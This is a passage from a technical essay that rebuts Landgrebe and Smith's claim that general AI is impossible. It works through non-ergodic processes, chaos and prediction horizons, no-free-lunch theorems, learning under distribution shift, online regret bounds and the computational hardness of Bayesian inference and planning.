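The typical player, by contrast, loses almost the whole stake. Over a long run about half the rounds are wins, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 of each, the player has 0.9⁵⁰ of the stake, or about 0.5%. Only about 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, because that takes at least 56 wins. A few enormous winners account for the high average. Someone with 71 wins has more than a million times the stake, but only about one player in 60,000 does that well.

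So the average over all players is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them. But the gamble is easy to model, since two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this simple example has a regularity they think real complex systems lack.

### From non-ergodic data to a failure of learning

Training a model means choosing a function f that has a low average loss on n examples,

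R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. The hope is that the expected loss on future examples, R(f), will also be low. This is reasonable if the future examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that when the process is non-ergodic, the distribution that the model meets in use differs from the one it was trained on, so a low training loss guarantees nothing. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

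Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on a different distribution. But a process can be non-ergodic without any change in distribution. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it for ever. The average over all runs is 50% heads, but the share of heads in any single run approaches either 80% or 20%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition.

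It is also very easy to learn. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. Once heads lead by five, the odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. A learner who goes by the majority of 21 tosses picks the wrong coin less than once in 1,000 cases. The learner doesn't need to know the two biases in advance, because after 10,000 tosses the observed share of heads has about a 99% probability of being within one percentage point of the true bias.

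Non-ergodicity does cause trouble if a model trains on one run and then has to predict another. A model that has seen only the first coin will do badly on the second. Training on many runs solves this, because the model can then learn that there are two kinds of coin and use the first few tosses of a new run to tell which kind is being tossed.

A learner would fail to predict a coin whose bias can change at any moment in ways unrelated to anything before. This is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the examples a model is trained on and those it is used on. How much a shift harms the model's performance depends on how the old and new distributions are related, and knowing that a process is non-ergodic is not enough to determine this.

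Landgrebe and Smith believe that people can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But if a situation had nothing in common with anything in a person's life or in human evolution, the person could do no better than guess. People who do better than guessing must be using some regularity that connects the new situation with the past, and the argument from ergodicity does not rule out a machine learning that regularity too.

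### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chaos puts a limit on prediction even when the laws governing a system never change. If ε is the error in our knowledge of the system's present state, the error after a time t is roughly ε · e^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states move apart. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon, which Ganguly states in a slightly more general form:

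t ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. If the initial temperature error is 0.1 °C and we can tolerate 3.2 °C, the error can double five times before the forecast fails, and the horizon is ten days. To extend it to 20 days, we would have to measure the initial state 32 times as precisely. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster.

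A horizon of this kind applies to predictions of a single trajectory, but typical behaviour may be predictable indefinitely. For example, the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic. Errors double at each step on average, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 0.1 after 30 steps. But for almost every starting value, the sequence spends exactly a third of its time below 1/4 in the long run. The process is also ergodic, so a system can be chaotic without being non-ergodic.

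In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine could at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. The comparison is less discouraging than they intend. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing operational forecasts from a machine-learned model called AIFS. The model learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without being given the equations of physics, and on many measures it is more accurate than the centre's physics-based model. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces a set of possible forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is.

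The atmosphere is one of Landgrebe and Smith's standard examples of a complex system, so AIFS is a counterexample to the idea that learning from past data cannot produce a useful predictive model of such a system. AIFS has not removed the limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, and nobody can say whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now. But a machine would not have to make forecasts like that to match human intelligence.

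Simon makes the same distinction for brains. Scientists may be unable to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, we may be unable to build a copy of a particular person that makes all the same choices, but general AI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) repeats a stronger claim by the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, that a proper model of a complex system must be at least as complex as the system itself. It still concludes only that precise predictions of behaviour are impossible, and that a person's general dynamics may be predictable in a given context.

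### Does general AI have to emulate a brain?

The most important objection is to the second premise, that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to build general AI. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which requires only the same outputs for the same inputs, from emulating it, which also requires the same internal steps. A calculator gives the same sums as an accountant without working as the accountant's brain does. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly but still don't understand feathers. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers aim for simulation, and that even this need not match any specific person, since human intelligence covers a wide range.

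The Astral Codex Ten reviewer adds that the brain does more than produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to reproduce. The reviewer grants that emulation is difficult. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2023 they still could not model its behaviour. This supports Landgrebe and Smith on emulation. However, language models could already write fluent essays by then, which suggests that emulation is a poor measure of what AI can do.

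Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general AI. One is to let it evolve, which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed because evolution has already produced human intelligence. They reply that nobody knows how to engineer a living thing's drive to survive or to mimic the pressures of natural selection. That is a fair objection to Chalmers's inference that people can repeat what evolution did. But evolution produced intelligence without a predictive model of a brain, so such a model is not always necessary.

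This bears on the third premise too. Engineers often build things by trial and error, and the people who train a large neural network cannot predict most of what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith answer that if a device works, a mathematical model of it exists or can be built, and that a trained network is itself an algorithm. But then the model may come with the machine or after it, so the premise no longer means that engineers must first have a predictive model of the brain, and the argument depends on that requirement.

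Simon also examines the claim that an intelligent machine would have to model its complex surroundings. The argument is that people cope with the weather and the stock market, but a computer could do so only with adequate models, which are impossible. Simon asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people don't cope either. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means muddling through with rules of thumb, a computer can use them too. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument in this form is flawed and say it is not theirs. But they say in their 2021 paper that an artificial agent would have to cope with an environment of complex systems that nobody can model, so Simon's objection applies to that paper.

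Their example there is a self-driving car in dense San Francisco traffic, which might meet a flock of low-flying birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. They demand that such cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof would guarantee. Rapaport replies that the cars only have to be at least as safe as human drivers, whose reliability has not been proved either. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in San Francisco since 2022. They operate within limits and make mistakes, but unfamiliar combinations of events have not made the task impossible.

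Rapaport's last objection is to the word "impossible". He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but give evidence only for the first. They say that a solution would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg judged it out of reach. Rapaport notes that this is an appeal to authority. The comparison with perpetual motion does not support the second claim either, because well-established laws of physics forbid such a machine, but no known law forbids new kinds of models.

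The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests reading the book as an argument about safety instead. People often build complex systems they do not understand, so the difficulty of modelling such systems may not prevent general AI. But it could prevent anyone from formally guaranteeing what a general AI will do.

### Simulating the physics of a brain

A more direct reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, since an ordinary one cannot meet this standard for quantum systems. Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument in three steps:

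1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system evolves over a time t by the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energy and the interactions between its parts.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer can simulate that evolution as precisely as we like, so nothing rules out simulating a brain.

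Landgrebe and Smith first reply that the principle is a conjecture, which is true, and that modern physics has only incomplete models of nature. But if the principle were false for brains, no computer could simulate some part of the brain's physics. Penrose believes this, whereas Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. They can doubt the principle, but their argument does not require it to be false.

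The second reply is much stronger. Applying the principle to a brain requires its Hamiltonian and initial state, which nobody can obtain. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the simulation would have to include those too. The computation would also be impractical on an ordinary computer, which may need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, numbers to describe the state of just 100 particles with two possible states each. The principle therefore offers no practical way to build general AI, much as the universal approximation theorem does not provide a way to train a network.

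Their third reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, but a living brain is not a predictive model of its environment either. An exact simulation connected to suitable senses and a body would respond to new situations as well as the original person does. It would be a general AI by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, which requires only an intelligence equivalent to that of human beings.

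The argument therefore depends on the second reply, which changes the kind of impossibility at issue. The book says that general AI is impossible for a priori mathematical reasons, just as no program can exist that solves the halting problem. The essay allows that a brain might be simulable in principle but denies that anyone can obtain the model. If a program for general AI does exist, whether people can find it depends on what they can measure, what they can learn from data and how long the search takes.

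## What can be learned from arbitrary or changing data

Landgrebe and Smith's argument from ergodicity assumes that a model can generalise only if the data it is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. If that is right, no learner can be relied on in an open-ended environment. But learning theorists have studied what a learner can still do when the distribution changes, or when the data follow no distribution. They have also proved a theorem that looks even worse for machine learning, because it applies even when the distribution stays the same.

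### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible problem. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose that a learner has tried five kinds and all were bland. Three kinds are left, so 2³ = 8 of the 256 rules still fit. Writing 0 for bland and 1 for tasty, we can compare a learner that expects the pattern to continue with one that expects the opposite:

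| True labels of the three unseen kinds | Errors if the learner guesses 000 | Errors if the learner guesses 111 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over the eight rules | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners are wrong half the time on average. So is every other learner, because each unseen kind is tasty under four of the eight rules and bland under the other four. More data would not help. After a learner had seen seven kinds, two rules would remain, and the eighth kind would be tasty under one and bland under the other.

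The same reasoning applies to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. It holds back some of the data and picks the algorithm that predicts that data best. Averaged over all problems, picking the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well.

The PAC bound given earlier is consistent with this because it assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known set H. If H contains every possible rule for 20-bit inputs, ln|H| is about 727,000, and the bound requires about 73 million examples for an error rate of 1%, about 70 times the number of possible inputs. With H restricted to programs of up to 1,000 bits, 70,000 examples were enough.

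If the theorem were an argument against general AI, it would also be an argument against human intelligence, because it covers every way of getting from data to predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that giving every rule the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It is like labelling each kind of bowl by tossing a coin, so that the bowls already tried tell us nothing about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept from the theorem that every learner needs an inductive bias.

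In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert calls the uniform average a tool rather than a description of the world, and explains that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He also warns that an algorithm cannot be defended just by saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Every algorithm does badly on some non-uniform distributions, so its defenders have to argue that its bias suits real problems.

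### Simple data and simple models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make that argument for neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all possible data is complex by this measure, since fewer than one in 500,000 bit strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

A model that predicts well can be used to compress data. A label to which it gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, so a yes-or-no label predicted with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits instead of one. If the labels are random, the saving cannot exceed the size of the model, so a model much smaller than the dataset can do hardly better than chance. A large enough saving is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not random.

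Goldblum and colleagues found large savings on most of the tables they tried and on two standard sets of images, even after counting the bits needed to store the network and its code. They also turned tables, including one about airline delays, into images with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on them. Such networks are designed for pictures, in which neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the networks still predicted well. A bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

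The language model GPT-3 showed a similar preference for simplicity. Researchers gave it number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-2 models with random parameters, which had not been trained on any data, also favoured simple sequences, so training text may not be the only source of the preference.

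These experiments are good evidence that the bias of neural networks suits many real problems, and so that the no-free-lunch theorem does not prevent networks from learning them. They do not show that this bias suits every problem a general AI would face. People tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so the tested datasets may be easier than most.

A short description also doesn't guarantee that data can be learned, as ciphers show. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes later work by Jiang and colleagues that accounts for this. They distinguish the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data, which they call epiplexity, from what looks random to that learner. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity. They also found far more epiplexity in language than in images for a comparable amount of computing,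 which may help explain why training on text has worked so well.

### When the distribution changes

Suppose that a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and then gives it to a new user, whose email is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly this can go. For every rule h in a family H,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ.

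- ε_new(h) and ε_old(h) are the rule's error rates on the new and the old email.
- ½d measures how different the two kinds of email are, as far as rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the old email and some share of the new, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair.
- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in H achieves. It is large if the two users need different rules.

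To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with total error λ. On the new email, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the new email than on the old. On the old email, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound. If the old error is 3%, ½d is 5% and λ is 2%, the new user's error rate is at most 10%.

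The guarantee weakens gradually as the change of distribution gets bigger, so Landgrebe and Smith go too far when they conclude that such a change removes any guarantee.

The bound is hard to use in practice, though. The company can estimate d from unlabelled email, roughly by training a classifier to tell the old from the new, but this adds a sampling error of

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

Here m is the number of emails from each source, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Even with v = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Modern neural networks have a far larger v. Estimating λ requires labelled examples of the new email.

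λ cannot simply be dropped from the bound. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with evenly spaced points on a line. Every second point belongs to the old data and has the label 0. The points in between belong to the new data and have the label 1. The learner has to cut the line somewhere and label everything to the left of the cut 1 and everything to the right 0.

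One cut fits the old data perfectly and another fits the new. No point changes its label, and if the points are close together, the two datasets are spread along the line in almost the same way. But a learner trained on the old data labels everything 0 and mislabels nearly all the new data.

Without labelled examples from the new distribution, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless the training distribution and the new one are similar and some single rule works well on both. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are often easy to obtain.

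These results support Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about a learner that gets no feedback in its new surroundings. The problem is much easier with feedback. The company can train the filter to minimise α times its error on the new user's labelled email plus 1 − α times its error on the old email. The possible harm from the shift is then at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which falls to zero as α approaches 1. But a larger α also makes the filter rely more on the new user's email, and there may be little of it at first.

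### Data without a fixed distribution

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The inputs X₁, X₂, … can come from any random process, and an unknown rule f labels each one. The learner succeeds if, whatever f is, its average error on future inputs approaches zero as it sees more examples.

Hanneke found exactly which processes allow this when only the first n examples are labelled. However the possible inputs are divided into a finite or infinite list of separate regions, the share of future inputs that fall in regions containing none of the first n examples must shrink to zero as n grows.

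Every stationary process, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time, meets this condition, whether or not it is ergodic. Some processes without stable averages also meet it. In one example, two inputs alternate in blocks, each about twice as long as everything before it. The share of the first input keeps swinging between about one quarter and three quarters, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. Like the bag of two coins, it is still easy to learn, because the learner only has to remember two labels.

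The condition fails if the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, because every input is new and its label may be unrelated to all the earlier ones. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, which depends on allowing every possible f. If the label depends only on whether the number is even, the task is easy. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) characterises the families of rules that are learnable in this sense under every process, when the learner sees the correct label after each prediction.

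Hanneke proved that no method that fixes its predictor after training can succeed on every learnable process, at least when the inputs can vary continuously. Some methods can succeed on all of them by continuing to adapt to the unlabelled inputs they receive.

If the learner also sees the right label after each prediction, it can succeed on more processes. Hanneke offered $5,000 for settling whether one method could succeed on all of these, and $1,000 for confirming which processes they are. Blanchard's *Universal Online Learning* (2022) solved both problems. Learning is possible exactly when, for every way of dividing the inputs into regions, the number of regions visited in T steps grows more slowly than T. One method succeeds on all of these processes. It copies the label of the most similar past example, but deletes each example after using it twice, which limits the errors a misleading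 example can cause.

A learner can fail this test and still be right most of the time. Suppose nine out of ten inputs are repeats and the tenth is always new, with an unpredictable yes-or-no label. A learner that memorises everything is wrong only 5% of the time, but it fails the test because its error rate never approaches zero.

The theory gives no number of examples after which the error will be small, and it assumes that f never changes. Hanneke also proved that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process is learnable. So neither Landgrebe and Smith nor their critics could use such a test to settle whether the human environment is learnable in this sense.

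Developers usually stop changing a language model's parameters before releasing it, but its predictions still depend on all the text in its context, so it can adapt to that text. In the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, GPT-3 predicted the later terms of a number sequence with more confidence than the earlier ones, and larger versions improved faster. This is only weak evidence about unfamiliar environments, because GPT-3's training data probably included many similar sequences.

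### Learning against an opponent

Online learning theory has guarantees even when the right answers change arbitrarily, but only relative to other predictors. Suppose that N "experts", which can be any prediction rules, each predict a yes-or-no outcome in each of T rounds. The learner aims to make only a few more mistakes than the best expert, and the difference is called regret.

A simple method is to give each expert the weight e^(−ηM), where M is its number of mistakes so far, and to follow an expert picked at random in proportion to these weights. The total weight starts at N, and its final value limits the regret:

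1. If the best expert makes L* mistakes, the final total is at least e^(−ηL*), because that expert's weight alone is that large.
2. In a round where the learner has probability q of being wrong, the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). If the learner expects L mistakes over all T rounds, the final total is therefore at most N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
3. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. With η = √(8 ln N/T), the right-hand side is √((T/2) ln N).

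With 1,000 experts, the regret is at most about 186 mistakes over 10,000 rounds, or 1.9% of the rounds, and at most 0.19% over a million rounds. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an opponent who knows the method and all the learner's past choices, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the learner's next random choice.

This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that guarantees require a fixed distribution. But if every expert is bad, the learner will be too. Even the best single expert may do poorly in a changing world, so we can instead compare the learner with the best plan that switches between experts up to ten times. Treating each such plan as an expert raises ln N from 6.9 to about 153, and the regret bound to about 875 mistakes. If the best expert changes in every round, the bound is useless.

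Guarantees are also harder to get when feedback is incomplete. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) proves that if an opponent sets the rewards, no single method succeeds in every case where some method could. This supports a limited version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim, since no learner is best in all such environments, but many of these environments are still learnable.

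A general AI could hardly rely on 1,000 hand-picked experts. If we instead use all programs of up to 1,000 bits as experts, ln N is only about 694, and the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 1,860 mistakes. But the method would have to update about 2¹⁰⁰¹ weights in every round, which no computer could do.

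## The intractability of exact and approximate inference

Even a system with nothing left to learn could run out of computing time. For example, a system that knew how common each disease is and how often each disease causes each symptom would still have to work out which diseases a given patient probably has. Computer scientists have proved that this task, called probabilistic inference, is NP-hard in general, even if an approximate answer is enough. Planning and some other tasks that seem essential to general intelligence are at least as hard. If a general AI had to solve every instance of these problems, nobody could build one that ran in a reasonable time.

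### Inference in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network describes the joint probabilities of many variables. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. No variable may influence itself, even indirectly. The probability of a complete set of values is then a product with one factor from each table:

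Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others.

Suppose 100 people stand in a line and pass on a yes-or-no message, with a 1% chance of it being reversed each time. How likely is the last person to have the right message? The brute-force method is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of messages in which the last person is right. One hundred yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations.

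But each person hears only from the one before. If pᵢ is the probability that person i has the right message, then

pᵢ₊₁ = 0.99pᵢ + 0.01(1 − pᵢ).

Applying this rule 99 times, starting from p₁ = 1, takes a few hundred arithmetic steps and gives p₁₀₀ ≈ 0.57. This shortcut works because nothing before person i matters once we know pᵢ. There may be no such shortcut in a network where many variables influence each other along several routes.

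### From a logical formula to a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the reason is that a Bayesian network can encode any SAT problem. The translation goes like this:

1. For each variable in the formula, create a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2.
2. For each clause, create a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. It is true with probability 1 if they satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 otherwise.
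3. Combine the clause nodes two at a time with "and" nodes, until a single node F is true exactly when the whole formula is. (One "and" node for all m clauses would need a table with 2ᵐ rows.)

All 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables are equally likely, so Pr(F = true) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ.

In the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), setting x₁ to true satisfies the first clause. The second clause then requires x₃ to be true, while x₂ can take either value, which gives two satisfying assignments. Setting x₁ to false satisfies the second clause. The first then requires x₂ to be true, while x₃ can take either value, which gives two more. So 4 of the 8 assignments satisfy the formula, and Pr(F = true) = 0.5.

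A formula is satisfiable exactly when this probability is above zero. A polynomial-time inference method would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

### Estimates and counting

In practice, nobody needs to distinguish a probability of 0.546780 from one of 0.546781, an example from *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*. Confusing 0.01 with 0.96 does matter, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimates too rough to rule out that mistake are NP-hard to compute.

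They considered two kinds of estimate. The first, a relative approximation, must be within a fixed factor of the true probability. It is therefore zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so computing it would be enough to decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

An absolute approximation only has to be within a fixed distance ε of the true probability. To see why this is hard too, take a formula with N satisfying assignments and add a variable z that is true with probability 1/2. Suppose we observe that either z is true and the formula is satisfied, or z is false and all the formula's variables are true. The first case can happen in N ways and the second in one, all equally likely, so the probability that z is true is N/(N + 1). For the formula above, that is 4/5.

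The probability is zero for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 1/2 for a satisfiable one, so we could tell them apart with an estimate accurate to within 0.2. We can widen the gap by adding seven variables that are free when z is true but must all be true when z is false. The probability for a satisfiable formula is then at least 128/129, and we could solve SAT even with an estimate that might be off by 0.49.

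Huggins notes that a fast randomised algorithm for either kind of estimate would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

If we have no observations, we can estimate an event's probability by simulating the network from parents to children and counting how often the event occurs. About 26,500 runs are enough for a 99% chance of being within 0.01 of the true probability, no matter how many variables there are. But if we have observations, we must discard the runs that disagree with them. If the observed combination has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, only about one run in a billion is usable.

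*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) connects inference with counting, because computing the probability that a formula is true requires knowing how many assignments satisfy it. Counting these assignments can be much harder than finding one. The formula in the example has at most two variables per clause, so it belongs to 2-SAT, whose satisfiability is easy to decide. But Roth proved that counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas, including monotone ones, which never use "not" and can always be satisfied by setting every variable to true. For most of these restricted types, Roth found that even estimating the count is intractable.

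### Relevance, planning and partial information

Fodor's argument from the frame problem, mentioned earlier, also concerns the amount of computation needed to draw conclusions. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the problem in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. A robot's description of the world must specify both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, it must state that moving a cup does not change the colour of the wall. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take up to 100,000 extra axioms. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that one axiom per fact is often enough.

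Fodor was concerned with the broader problem of how a mind can determine which of its beliefs are relevant to a question when any of them might be. Van Rooij and colleagues include this ability in their idea of AGI, which has to be "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". Checking 1,000 beliefs one at a time is easy, but the task becomes intractable if the mind has to consider every combination, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

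There are feasible options in between. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, typically compute how relevant each word in a text is to each later word. For a text of 100,000 words, that is about five billion pairs, which is well within reach of current hardware. The model may still fail to detect that three remote facts matter together, but people often miss such things too.

Planning is another common example. Van Rooij (2018), in *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, lists it among the intractable theories of cognition and cites work by Tom Bylander, who proved in 1994 that planning in STRIPS, a standard formalism in which actions have preconditions and effects, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and its hardest problems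 are called PSPACE-complete.

Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. Nobody makes plans that long, so we can restrict the problem to plans of polynomial length. The problem then drops from PSPACE to NP because a computer can check such a plan quickly, though finding one may still be hard.

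Acting under partial information adds another difficulty, because a good plan must depend on what the agent observes along the way. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. For tasks of unlimited length, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches its goal with a given probability.

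*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes the general task as choosing a rational action in each situation an agent can face, and notes that some special cases of this task are NP-hard or worse. A problem is at least as hard as its special cases, so choosing rationally in every possible situation is intractable. But a general AI only has to match people, who don't choose rationally in every situation.

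### Human thought has to be feasible

Cognitive scientists have drawn a different conclusion from these theorems. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) explains the tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij developed in a 2008 article. According to this thesis, people have limited resources, so their cognitive abilities must be ones they can exercise in a realistic amount of time. A theory that implies people solve an NP-hard problem on arbitrary inputs is therefore probably too general.

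The thesis therefore counts against treating the hardness of inference as a barrier to general AI. If people reason about causes in a few seconds, then at least one physical system can feasibly do it. An argument that AI cannot do the same would have to explain why a machine could not use the brain's method, and hardness theorems do not explain that.

The popular reply that the brain only approximates ideal inference is not enough, as Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij pointed out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, which is the most likely assignment of true or false to each of a set of hypotheses, given some observations. A doctor deciding which combination of diseases best accounts for a patient's symptoms faces a problem of this type. Finding the best explanation is NP-hard,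 and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one with a probability of at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

But modellers regularly run approximate algorithms that are fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such algorithms work well only on some of the inputs the theory covers. They recommend identifying these inputs and restricting the theory to them, and they expect this can make Bayesian models tractable.

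Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, likewise reject the idea that people compute an intractable function using heuristics, and propose revising the theory of what people compute. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, finds problems with three readings of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference. These are serious objections to some theories in psychology, but they matter less to an AI developer, whose system does not have to approximate any particular ideal as long as it performs well enough in the situations it encounters.

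### Limited structure

One way to make inference tractable is to restrict how densely the variables are connected, which is usually measured by treewidth. Treewidth is defined on the undirected graph formed by linking any two parents that share a child and ignoring the direction of all links. A cover of this graph is a set of overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, such that every two linked variables are together in some group and all the groups containing a given variable are connected within the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the cover that makes this size smallest.

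A line of people passing on a message has a treewidth of 1, since groups of two neighbours are enough. For n variables with k values each and a treewidth of w, standard algorithms take roughly n · kʷ⁺¹ steps. The table shows how long this takes for 100 yes-or-no variables on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Treewidth | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 0.4 microseconds |
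| 10 | 200,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 minutes |
| 50 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 years |
| 70 | 2 × 10²³ | 7 million years |

Inference is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that some algorithm solves it in at most f(w) · nᶜ steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast but depends only on the parameter w. The number of steps can therefore grow faster than polynomially only in w, so large inputs are manageable if w is small.

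Van de Pol and colleagues illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find a short round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, but if the cities all lie on a circle, the salesperson can simply go round it. More generally, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of cities that would not touch a rubber band stretched around all the cities.

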